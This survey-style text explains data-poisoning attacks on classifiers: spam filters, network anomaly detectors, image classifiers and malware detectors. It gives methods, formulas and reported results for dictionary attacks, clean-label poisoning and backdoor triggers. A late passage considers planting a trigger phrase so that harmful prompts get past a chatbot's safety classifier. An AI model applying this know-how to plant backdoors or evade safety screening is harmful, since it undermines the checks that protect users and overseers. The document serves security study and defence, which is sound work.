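Here χ²₂ₙ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and S is H with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). H is close to 1 when the words' scores are high, and S is close to 1 when they are low. By default the filter marks a message as legitimate if I is at most 0.15, as spam if I is above 0.9, and as unsure in between.

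### The dictionary attack

An attacker who knows only what language the victim uses can send emails containing a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried this with the 98,568 words of the Aspell English dictionary, and with the 90,000 most common words in a collection of postings to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Their training set was 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron.

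At a poisoning rate of 1%, messages containing the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, a thesis by Rubinstein, another member of the team, gives 40% for the same rate. The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. An idealised attack that included every possible word soon made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam.

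The attack is larger than the 1% figure suggests. With 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and the Aspell version 7 times as many. Messages of that size should be easy to spot. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to checks on length or vocabulary, but they didn't test this.

Moving the filter's thresholds isn't an adequate repair. Nelson and colleagues tried it, on the reasoning that the attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail. They trained the filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. The filter then never marked legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. (Rejecting messages that reduced accuracy in a trial run worked much better against dictionaries.)

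Someone may have tried something similar outside the laboratory. Nelson reproduces four real emails that resemble attack messages. None of them advertises anything, and three contain many rare words that a filter would probably learn as signs of spam. But the senders' aims are unknown. A spammer might send similar emails to test which words get through a filter, which would be an exploratory attack.

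### The focused attack

The victim of a dictionary attack soon notices legitimate mail in the spam folder. Often the attacker wants this, because a user who gives up on the filter will see the spammer's advertisements. The focused attack is meant to block one expected message without affecting other mail. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid. The contractor sends spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and employees, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

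The attacker doesn't need to know the whole message. In an experiment with 300 attack messages and 20 target messages, guessing 30% of a target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. The spam scores of the guessed words rose sharply. The scores of the other words fell slightly because the attack messages didn't contain them, but not enough to cancel the rise.

The number of messages the attacker has to send is less clear. Nelson and colleagues report that adding 100 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 blocked the target 32% of the time when the attacker had an even chance of guessing each word. *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) reports nearly 100% for the same number of messages when the attacker knew half the words. Barreno averaged over 200 runs but doesn't explain the difference. Both sources describe 300 messages as 16%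 of the original training set, although 300 is 6% of 5,000 and 3% of 10,000. The experiments show that the attack can work with partial knowledge, but neither success rate is a safe basis for estimating how many messages it needs.

### Why repeated retraining helps an attacker

Gradual poisoning exploits the fact that each version of a classifier helps select the data for the next. Nelson describes a simple anomaly detector that uses the average of its past data as the centre of a sphere of radius R and treats anything outside the sphere as an anomaly. To make the detector accept a point far outside the sphere, an attacker can add examples just inside the edge nearest the target, so that the centre moves towards that point.

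Suppose the detector has n clean examples and keeps all its data. If the attacker adds m examples at the edge before a single round of retraining, the centre moves by R·m/(n + m). This is always less than R, however many examples the attacker adds. If the detector retrains after every example, the attacker can place each new one at the edge of the sphere's latest position, and the total shift is

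$$R\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n+i} \approx R\ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right)$$

which has no upper limit. With 1,000 clean examples, the attacker needs about 1,720 poisoned ones to move the centre by one radius, and about 6,390 to move it by two. So retraining lets the attacker reach points that would otherwise be out of range, but the cost rises steeply with distance.

### Poisoning a network detector

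*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied poisoning of the backbone-network detector introduced earlier, using traffic from the Abilene network. The detector is meant to detect denial-of-service attacks that flood a route with traffic, but it can measure only the total traffic on each link, which combines many routes.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so on Abilene four such directions account for most of the variation. The detector treats these as normal and looks at what remains. Let x be the link volumes at one moment, μ their average in the training data, and R the projection that removes the four normal directions. The detector raises an alarm if

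$$\lVert R(x - \mu)\rVert^2 > Q$$

where Q is a threshold. An attack of volume δ adds δr to x, where r has a 1 for each link on the attacked route and a 0 for every other link. Only the part δRr affects the test. If r lies mostly within the normal directions, Rr is small and a large attack can pass.

The poisoner therefore tries to turn one of the normal directions towards r. PCA looks for variance, so the attacker adds traffic (the researchers call it chaff) that makes the volume on the target route vary more. A constant extra load wouldn't help, because the detector subtracts the average. In one scheme the attacker watches the link where the traffic enters the network and adds chaff only when it is already busy:

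$$a(t) = \big(\max\{0,\; x_s(t) - \alpha\}\big)^{\theta}$$

Here x_s(t) is the current volume on that link, α is typically the average, and θ sets the strength of the attack. The attack adds traffic only when the link is already busy.

This scheme caused the rise in missed attacks mentioned earlier, from 3.67% to 28%, with 10% more traffic and only one week of training. The detector still caught most attacks, but they were more than seven times as likely to get through.

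Nelson also considered an unrealistic attacker who knows all present and future traffic and can add chaff anywhere. In his approximate solution, this attacker's best plan was to put all the chaff on the links of the target route, rather than to poison a large, influential route and then attack a different one. A realistic attacker who controls the entrance to the target route is therefore already well placed.

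### Poisoning over several weeks

A sudden 10% rise in traffic might attract attention, so the researchers also tested a slower version called the Boiling Frog attack. They retrained the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever the current detector had flagged as an anomaly. The attacker starts with a little chaff and multiplies the amount by a fixed factor each week. Some of it passes the current detector and enters the next training set. The retrained detector then tolerates more traffic along that route, so slightly more chaff can pass the following week. When the detector has shifted far enough, the attacker stops adding chaff and launches the denial-of-service attack. Nelson suggests this would suit someone with a date in mind, such as an election or the Super Bowl.

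The team tried increasing the chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% and 15% a week. At 15% the amount doubles in about five weeks, and at 1% in about 70. The two faster schedules greatly increased the share of missed attacks within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks to reach the same level. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that the gradual approach needs much less chaff than a one-week attack and only moderately more time. Removing anomalies before retraining doesn't prevent the gradual attack, because the detector used to find them has already been trained on the attacker's earlier traffic.

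The researchers' own detector, ANTIDOTE, replaces ordinary PCA with a version that uses a measure of spread less affected by extreme values. It also sets its alarm threshold by a different rule, because the original rule would have flagged too much normal traffic. Without poisoning, the two detectors performed about equally well. With 10% chaff, the original detector's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms became much worse, while ANTIDOTE's changed only slightly.

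ANTIDOTE also corrected a weakness unrelated to poisoning. The two traffic flows between Chicago and Los Angeles strongly influenced the original detector's model of normal traffic, which made attacks along them easy to miss. ANTIDOTE did not have this weakness, though both detectors were moderately weak on traffic entering and leaving the network at Washington.

Operators of industrial equipment also rely on detectors of this kind. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues consider neural networks that detect attacks on such equipment. They argue that an attacker who only evades the detector will find it hard to do much physical damage, and so has a reason to try poisoning it first.

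### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

The attacks on SpamBayes and on the network detector are instances of one mathematical problem. Take the learner from the first section, which picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on its training set X. The attacker adds a set of examples P and measures the damage on a separate set of clean examples V. An attacker who wants as many errors as possible has to solve

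$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{(x,y)\in V} \ell(y, f_P(x))$$

$$\text{where} \quad f_P = \arg\min_{f\in\Omega} \sum_{(x,y)\in X\cup P} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\rho(f)$$

The set 𝒫 contains every set of examples P that the attacker could insert, given limits on their number, labels and content. The problem has two levels because the attacker can't choose the classifier directly. For each P, the attacker has to work out which classifier the learner would produce and then how badly it would perform.

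The best attack on SpamBayes is easy to find. The learner only counts words, so adding one word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never makes a message look more legitimate. The best attack therefore includes every word that the next legitimate message might contain. This is a dictionary attack if the attacker knows nothing about that message, and a focused attack if the attacker knows some of its words. The best attack on PCA is harder to find, because chaff on one link can change all the normal directions at once. Nelson couldn't solve the PCA problem analytically and simplified it.

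In a label-flipping attack, the attacker changes the labels of existing examples but not the examples themselves, as a dishonest labeller might. The second sum then runs over the relabelled training set instead of X ∪ P. Even this restricted problem is too large to solve by trying every option, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels out of 100, and each would require training a new classifier. Attackers therefore use rules of thumb or flip labels at random.

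*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio et al., 2012) introduced a more efficient search. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible between them, and only the examples nearest to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine its position. The attacker starts with a mislabeled example and adjusts its features step by step, each time in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss on V.

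To find that direction, the attacker has to predict how retraining would respond to a small change in the poisoned example. Let J be the learner's training objective, θ* the parameters that minimise it, and x_c the poisoned example. If J is smooth, its slope with respect to θ is zero at the minimum, and differentiating that condition gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{dx_c} = -\left(\nabla^2_\theta J\right)^{-1} \nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta J$$

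A support vector machine's objective isn't smooth everywhere, but a similar calculation works as long as the same examples continue to determine the boundary. The attacker can then estimate the effect of each adjustment without retraining from scratch. The search may stop at a local peak, so the examples it finds may not be the most harmful ones.

### Why deep networks are harder to degrade

The calculation is much less reliable for a deep neural network. The matrix that the formula inverts has one row and one column for each parameter, so for a network with 10 million parameters it would have 100 trillion entries. Attackers can approximate it, but the formula also assumes that training reaches a well-defined minimum. A deep network has many minima, training usually stops before reaching any of them exactly, and the result depends on the random starting point and the order of the examples.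 Poison tuned on one training run may therefore do less harm in another. The attacker could instead trace the effect of each example through every step of training, but this takes a lot of memory and computation.

A large network may also have enough capacity to memorise a few wrong examples without changing its other predictions. A support vector machine with a straight boundary can't do this as easily, because moving the boundary to fit one bad point changes how the model classifies others.

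Recent tests of indiscriminate poisoning provide only partial evidence. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) flipped labels at random in two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They trained three types of classifier on 8,000 images from each set and tested them on 2,000 clean ones. Two of the types, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, draw straight boundaries between classes. The third, a random forest, takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table gives the percentage of test images that each classifier labeled correctly.

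| Image set | Classifier | No labels flipped | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear support vector machine | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
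| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

The random forest lost less than one percentage point at every poisoning rate. Differences that small may be noise, since the researchers used a single random seed and the forest did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%. The two linear classifiers' losses are too large to dismiss as noise, but they are still modest given that a fifth of the labels were wrong.

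Random flipping is a weak attack, partly because it spreads the wrong labels across the nine other classes in each image set. Even with 20% of labels flipped, about 80% of the images of any one digit still have the right label, and each wrong label appears on only about 2%. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes did far more damage at a poisoning rate of 1%, because every attack message raised the spam scores of the same words. The systems are too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that an attack shouldn't be judged by its poisoning rate alone.

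Khan and Abusager didn't test any deep networks. Paracha (2026) tested a defence called SecureLearn on several types of classifier, including neural networks, and reports that accuracy stayed above 90% for every type under three poisoning attacks. That is encouraging for the defence, but it doesn't show how much harm the attacks would have done without it. Neither study is good evidence about large image classifiers or the language-model-based safety classifiers that screen chatbots. The difficulty of the two-level problem suggests that making such systems worse overall would take a lot of poison, but this is inferred from how they are trained rather than measured.

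## Planting errors that are exploited after deployment

Deep networks can memorise odd examples, which makes their overall accuracy hard to degrade but helps an attacker who wants only a few particular errors. In targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses in advance which inputs the classifier should get wrong and leaves those inputs unchanged. With a backdoor, the attacker can later add a trigger to any input to cause an error. Both kinds of error stay hidden during testing, and the attacker exploits them after the operator deploys the classifier.

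### Targeted poisoning with correctly labelled examples

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. An attacker wants it to pass one bag as safe. They can alter a small part of the training set, but not the picture the system will take of the bag.

This is the two-level problem from the previous section with a different goal. Let t be the target, meaning the input that the attacker wants misclassified, and let y_adv be the wrong label. The attacker chooses the poisoned examples P to solve

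$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \ell\big(y_{\text{adv}}, f_P(t)\big)$$

where f_P is still the classifier that the learner produces from the clean and poisoned data together.

An attacker who controls labels can simply add the target input t to the training set with the label they want, y_adv, and a large enough network will memorise it. But a reviewer who looked at the example would correct the label, and in many pipelines the attacker doesn't control labels. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, therefore looked for a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example has a label that a human reviewer would call correct.

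Their method, feature collision, exploits the structure of a deep network. The early layers turn an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer separates the classes with straight boundaries in the space of those numbers. Write φ(x) for the numbers that the network computes for an image x. The attacker takes a base image b from the class that t should end up in, and looks for a poison image

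$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the base image, and β sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the target t is a fish and b is a dog. The poison looks like a dog, so a reviewer rightly labels it a dog, but its features are almost the same as the fish's. When the operator retrains the last layer, the boundary has to turn until the poison falls on the dog side. The target lies beside the poison, so it is likely to end up on the dog side too. The target isn't in the training set, so misclassifying it adds no training error.

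Shafahi and colleagues tested this on transfer learning, in which a developer takes an existing network, freezes its early layers and trains only the last one on new data. They trained on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned picture, and the attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets they tried. Accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, and the decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees.

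The researchers warn that a perfect score isn't generally possible. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. The attacker also knew the frozen network, which is plausible when developers build on a popular public one.

One poison isn't enough when the operator retrains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tried this with a small network and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. The boundary barely moved. Instead, training changed the early layers and corrected the flaw that the poison relied on, so that the poison's features returned to those of its own class while the target's stayed where they were.

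To make the poison and the target harder to separate, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each poison, at 30% opacity, and used 50 poisons made from different base images. The attack then made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. Attacks worked more often on unusual targets, succeeding on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified with least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones. Even in these tests, the network started from weights that had already learned the task, which made it easier to attack than a network that starts from random weights.

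Feature collision also requires some knowledge of the victim's network, since two networks compute different features for the same picture. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) introduced poisons meant to work on unknown networks. Several poisons surround the target, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs. If a straight boundary has all the poisons on one side, the target must be on that side too, so no single poison has to match the target's features exactly.

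### Gradient matching

*MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks trained from random starting weights. The method simulates a few steps of the victim's training to estimate how changing a poisoned example would affect the trained model. Geiping and colleagues calculated that attacking CIFAR-10 this way takes as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data.

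Their own attack, gradient matching, avoids the simulation by looking at the direction of a training step. A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha g$$

Here g is the gradient of the training loss, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and α is the size of the step. Let L_adv(θ) be the loss that the network would have on the target if the target's label were y_adv. For a small step,

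$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\, g\rangle$$

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, the last term is positive and L_adv falls. Each step that fits the training data then also moves the target towards the wrong label.

Adding the mislabelled target to the training set would produce a gradient in exactly this direction. The attacker instead takes images that really do belong to the class y_adv and makes a small change Δᵢ to each image xᵢ, so that together they produce a similar gradient. The objective is to minimise

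$$B(\Delta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell(y_{\text{adv}}, f_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i))\big\rangle}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\rVert \;\cdot\; \lVert \sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell(y_{\text{adv}}, f_\theta(x_i + \Delta_i))\rVert}$$

B is 0 when the directions coincide and 1 when they are at right angles. Each pixel may change only by a limited amount, often 8 or 16 levels of brightness out of 255, so that the labels stay correct. In one of the paper's examples, slightly altered pictures of Labradors, all labelled as Labradors, make a network classify a particular otter as a Labrador.

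Geiping and colleagues prove that L_adv keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. Alignment is the weaker assumption, because the attacker tunes the poison on one trained network, while the victim's network starts from random weights and passes through very different ones during training. The evidence for the attack is therefore mainly experimental. The average alignment stayed positive throughout a poisoned training run, but in a clean run it turned negative after an early phase, which means that ordinary training was moving the target away from the wrong label.

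The attack worked on ImageNet, a set of more than a million pictures. When 0.05% of them were altered by at most 8 levels of brightness, a network trained from scratch gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on a graphics processor, and the researchers estimated that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days. They usually tried only ten targets per experiment, so the success rates are rough.

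They also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier without revealing its design. The attacker's label was the classifier's first choice in one of five runs and among its top five in all of them. The test used only one target and allowed changes of up to 32 levels. It shows that the poison can have some effect on an unknown system, but an attacker who needed the bag to pass would probably want a higher success rate.

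### From stamped pictures to a backdoor

A targeted attack works only on inputs the attacker chose in advance. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how to plant an error that an attacker can exploit repeatedly. They stamped a trigger on copies of some training images, changed the copies' labels to the class they wanted, and trained a network on the original and stamped images together. The stamped images had little in common apart from the trigger, so the network learned to associate the trigger with the label.

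The first experiment used a trigger as small as one bright pixel in the corner of an image of a handwritten digit, and tested all 90 ways of making one digit pass for another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of digits with the trigger. Its error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normal network.

The second experiment used American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned networks classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They tested only one real sign, but the result shows how someone could use such a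 backdoor without access to the computer that runs the classifier.

Some of the traffic-sign networks had groups of neurons that responded only when the trigger was present. Part of the backdoor survived when the researchers retrained the last layers of one network to recognise Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. Multiplying certain weights in the original network by 20, which is direct tampering rather than data poisoning, reduced the second figure to 45.1% but also lowered accuracy on clean signs somewhat.

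The attackers in *BadNets* also had the advantage of running the training themselves, and they sometimes changed its settings to make the backdoor work. For the digit experiment, *BadNets* reports success with stamped images making up 10% of the training set, more than most outsiders could hope to control. Khan and Abusager's experiments are closer to pure data poisoning because they changed only the examples. They stamped a white square on 5%, 10% or 20% of their training images and relabelled them. The trained classifiers then assigned between 96.7% and 100% of stamped test images to the attacker's class, depending on the classifier and the image set.

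### Why clean test accuracy reveals so little

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, give a formula that helps to explain these results. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, p(x) the density of clean inputs at x (how common inputs like x are), and q(x) the density of inputs with the trigger. Let π(x) be the probability that a clean input x really belongs to the attacker's class. An ideal learner, trained on the mixture, gives that class the probability

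$$\pi_{\text{poisoned}}(x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,\pi(x) + \rho\,q(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,q(x)}$$

For an ordinary input that the attacker's stamping could never produce, q(x) is 0 and the formula reduces to π(x), the same answer as without the poison. For a triggered input that never occurs naturally, p(x) is 0 and the probability is 1. Both results hold for any poisoning rate above zero. Real networks learn from limited data and only approximate this ideal, so the amount of poison matters in practice.

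An ordinary test set contains no triggered inputs, so testing on it can miss a backdoor. With 5% of its MNIST training images poisoned, Khan and Abusager's random forest classified 94.80% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.75% before poisoning, and assigned every image stamped with the trigger to the attacker's class. Flipping a fifth of the labels at random had hardly affected the same type of classifier in their experiments, so resistance to random label noise does not protect against a backdoor.

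Accuracy on clean inputs can sometimes reveal signs of a backdoor. With the bomb as a trigger, the average accuracy of Gu and colleagues' sign classifier fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, which a developer might put down to chance. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class the attacker wanted stop signs to be mistaken for, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A breakdown by class might therefore have raised suspicion, although it wouldn't have identified the trigger. Targeted poisoning is even harder to notice this way, because the only error that matters is on an input the tester has probably never seen.

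### Less conspicuous triggers

A reviewer who looked at the poisoned examples in *BadNets* would see stop signs with stickers on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. Later attackers tried to avoid using wrong labels, visible stickers or both.

In a clean-label backdoor that Turner and colleagues proposed in 2018, the attacker uses images that already belong to the desired class, so their labels are correct. The attacker alters each image slightly to make its real content harder for a network to recognise, then adds a patch, which becomes the easiest thing for the network to learn from. In the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues, the poisoned images have no visible patch but share almost the same features as patched images of another class, as in feature collision. The patch appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor.

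*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) re-examined FLIP, an earlier attack that changes only the training labels. The attacker first trains networks on conventionally backdoored data and records how their weights change. They then search for labels on the clean images that would make another network's weights change in a similar way. Every image in the resulting training set is genuine, and none contains the trigger.

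Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, or 3%. The trained network classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the picture carried the trigger, a faint wave pattern. A network trained with clean labels made that mistake 0.1% of the time. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by about three percentage points. This makes dishonest labellers more dangerous than the random label flips in the previous section would suggest, although a labeller would need to choose which images to mislabel and have the resources to train networks on the same pictures.

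Attackers can also vary the trigger. If all the poisoned examples share a fixed patch, a defender can look for it. For a sample-specific trigger, the attacker uses a program that computes a different change for each input. The poisoned images may then have no obvious pattern in common, but the attacker needs the same program later to activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained such a program to place triggered images in regions where clean images are rare. Their formula suggests this is the best position, because few clean examples there counteract the poison. They report success rates above 99% on four image sets. The changes to the images are hard to see, but the attacker also gives the poisoned images wrong labels.

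In speech classifiers, the trigger can be ultrasound, background music or a change in pitch. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a short stretch of speech converted to another speaker's timbre, which is meant to sound natural. They tested it on keyword spotting, which is recognising spoken commands. As in *BadNets*, their attacker can also control the training procedure, so the results are weaker evidence of what someone could achieve by only contributing recordings.

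The table compares targeted poisoning with backdoors in their usual forms.

| | Targeted poisoning | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed at training | Some training examples, and usually a similar network on which to design the poison | Some training examples, or only their labels in FLIP |
| Access needed later | None, as long as the target reaches the classifier | The ability to put the trigger on an input |
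| Labels | Correct in feature collision and gradient matching | Wrong in *BadNets* and FLIP, correct in clean-label versions |
| Visibility | Usually small changes to pixels, with little effect on clean accuracy | From an obvious sticker to a change that people don't notice, usually with little effect on clean accuracy |
| Reuse | Only on the chosen inputs | On any input that can carry the trigger, for as long as the backdoor lasts |

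Whether an attacker chooses targeted poisoning or a trigger often depends on who produces the input. A contractor who wants to block a rival's bid can't add a trigger to the rival's email, so they need targeted poisoning, such as the focused attack on SpamBayes. A malware author writes the malicious files and may release thousands of them, so a reusable trigger is more useful.

### Poisoning a malware detector through harmless files

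A malware author can't upload malware containing a trigger and call it harmless, because antivirus engines assign the labels. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) instead put the trigger in harmless files. The engines correctly label these files as harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless. The malware author then adds the same trigger to malware. In the 2013 campaign against antivirus companies, by contrast, the attacker wanted clean files to be mislabeled.

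The detectors in this study examine a file's features, such as its number of sections, without running it, so the trigger is a combination of feature values rather than a patch of pixels. The attacker has to choose values that influence the detector but don't stop the file from working.

Severi and colleagues chose them with SHAP, a method for explaining a classifier's output. For each file, SHAP gives every feature a number that is positive if the feature pushes the verdict towards malware and negative if it pushes it towards harmless. The numbers add up to the classifier's score. From these, the researchers built two kinds of trigger:

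- An independent trigger combines influential features with values that are rare or only weakly associated with either verdict. Few clean files contradict the poison, but the combination looks unusual.
- A combined trigger consists of values that occur together in real harmless files and already count towards a harmless verdict. It blends in better, because hundreds or thousands of genuine files may match it, but those files make it harder for the poison to change the detector.

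The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malicious. The researchers attacked two detectors, a set of decision trees and a neural network. They added the trigger to malware that a clean detector had recognised and measured how much of it the poisoned detector still caught.

They began with an attacker who could set any feature to any value found in harmless files, whether or not a program with that combination could exist. By poisoning 1% of the training set (6,000 files) with a trigger of just 8 features out of 2,351, this attacker reduced detection by the decision trees to less than 3%. With 0.25% of the training set poisoned, the best attack still got more than half of the malware through. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the false positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. The neural network was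 harder to attack and required a larger trigger.

The researchers then built a tool that modifies real Windows programs. Most of EMBER's features are hashed with a one-way function, so an attacker can't easily set them to chosen values, and others depend on one another. This left 17 features that the tool could change reliably. The researchers also tested PDF files and Android apps, using only changes that shouldn't affect how the file works.

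| Detector | Features the attacker could use | Poisoning rate | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, decision trees | Any 8 | 1% | Under 3% |
| Windows, neural network | Any 32 | 1% | 5% |
| Windows, decision trees | 17 changeable ones | 1% | 56% to 83%, depending on the trigger |
| PDF, random forest | 30 changeable ones | 1.5% | 21% |
| Android, linear support vector machine | 30 changeable ones | 2% | 43% |

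The range for the 17-feature attack comes from Severi and colleagues' tests of defences. In a separate test with the same 17 features, an attacker who could only query the detector reduced detection to 45%, so the results vary a good deal between runs. The combined trigger was the weakest, at 83%, but it was the only one that none of the researchers' screening methods could isolate in the Windows data, so the attacker had to give up some effectiveness to stay hidden.

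The attack weakened further when the attacker knew less. One attacker used the combined trigger with only the 17 changeable features, and relied on a substitute detector trained on a fifth of the data. Detection then fell by about 11 percentage points at a poisoning rate of 1%, and by about 40 points at 4%.

Adding the trigger sometimes broke the malware. Severi and colleagues applied it to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs for each detector and ran the modified programs in an isolated environment. The harmless programs always kept their correct label. Of the malware that the tool could modify, between 61% and 66% still behaved maliciously. This limits an attacker with a fixed collection of files, but one who writes their own malware could design it around the trigger.

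The amount of poison may be a bigger obstacle. Severi and colleagues say that commercial detectors need tens to hundreds of millions of training files. Poisoning 1% of them would take at least hundreds of thousands of uploads, whereas the 2013 campaign involved a few thousand. But the number required may not grow in proportion to the training set. The attacker would also need to know which features the detector uses, and all the attacks in this study assume that knowledge.

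The same approach might work on a safety classifier that screens prompts. An attacker could plant an unusual phrase in harmless text, let reviewers label the text correctly, and later put the phrase in harmful prompts to get them past the classifier. This is an inference from malware detectors, which process very different inputs. Carlini and colleagues poisoned a copy of Stable Diffusion's safety filter, but only to make it block a chosen picture, not to let harmful material through on demand.

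### How well the attacks survive a change of set-up

The attackers themselves designed many of the experiments behind these success rates. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the rates depended on the details of those experiments. The researchers first rebuilt the original tests and ran 100 trials of each attack with randomly chosen networks and images. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time, Zhu's surrounding attack 88%, the clean-label backdoor 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor 69%. The researchers then changed one part of each test at a time.

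Small changes towards normal practice made the attacks much less successful. Developers usually flip and crop training images at random to add variety. When the tests included this step, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of Zhu's attack from 88% to 19%. Training with the most common optimisation method for image networks also made both attacks less effective. The success rate of the hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used ResNet-18, a more widely used network than the one in the original test.

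Several of the original set-ups were also odd, because the victim adapted a network to data that it had already trained on. Some of the supposedly clean examples were visibly altered, including a picture of a cat that feature collision had made unrecognisable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the changes to 8 levels of brightness, every attack became weaker.

They proposed a common test, in which the attacker alters 1% of CIFAR-10 within that limit and the victim trains a network from scratch. Geiping and colleagues used it to compare gradient matching with the older attacks. The table gives success rates on three types of network.

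| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Zhu's surrounding attack | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, designed on one ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, designed on two networks of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Gradient matching was also sensitive to the set-up, but the attacker could correct for that. In one experiment that allowed larger changes to the poisoned images, it succeeded every time, but the rate fell to 32.5% when the victim flipped and cropped images during training. When the attacker also flipped and cropped images while designing the poison, the rate recovered to about 91%. The older attacks' failures therefore show that an attacker has to anticipate how the victim will train, not that clean-label poisoning is impractical.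 They also show that a success rate from one set-up is a poor guide to another.

The benchmark is also limited to attacks that make small changes to pixels and keep the correct labels. It doesn't test the cruder *BadNets* method, which uses a visible trigger and false labels and worked on every classifier that Khan and Abusager tried. If nobody inspects the training examples, an attacker could use the cruder method, so the fragility of the subtler ones may not matter.

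Recent work suggests that reproducibility is still a problem. Dey and Islam matched FLIP's published result for the wave-pattern trigger almost exactly, but with a small patch as the trigger, they got a success rate of 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original paper. Their result comes from a single run, so it doesn't settle which figure is more typical, but it is a reason for caution about the higher one.

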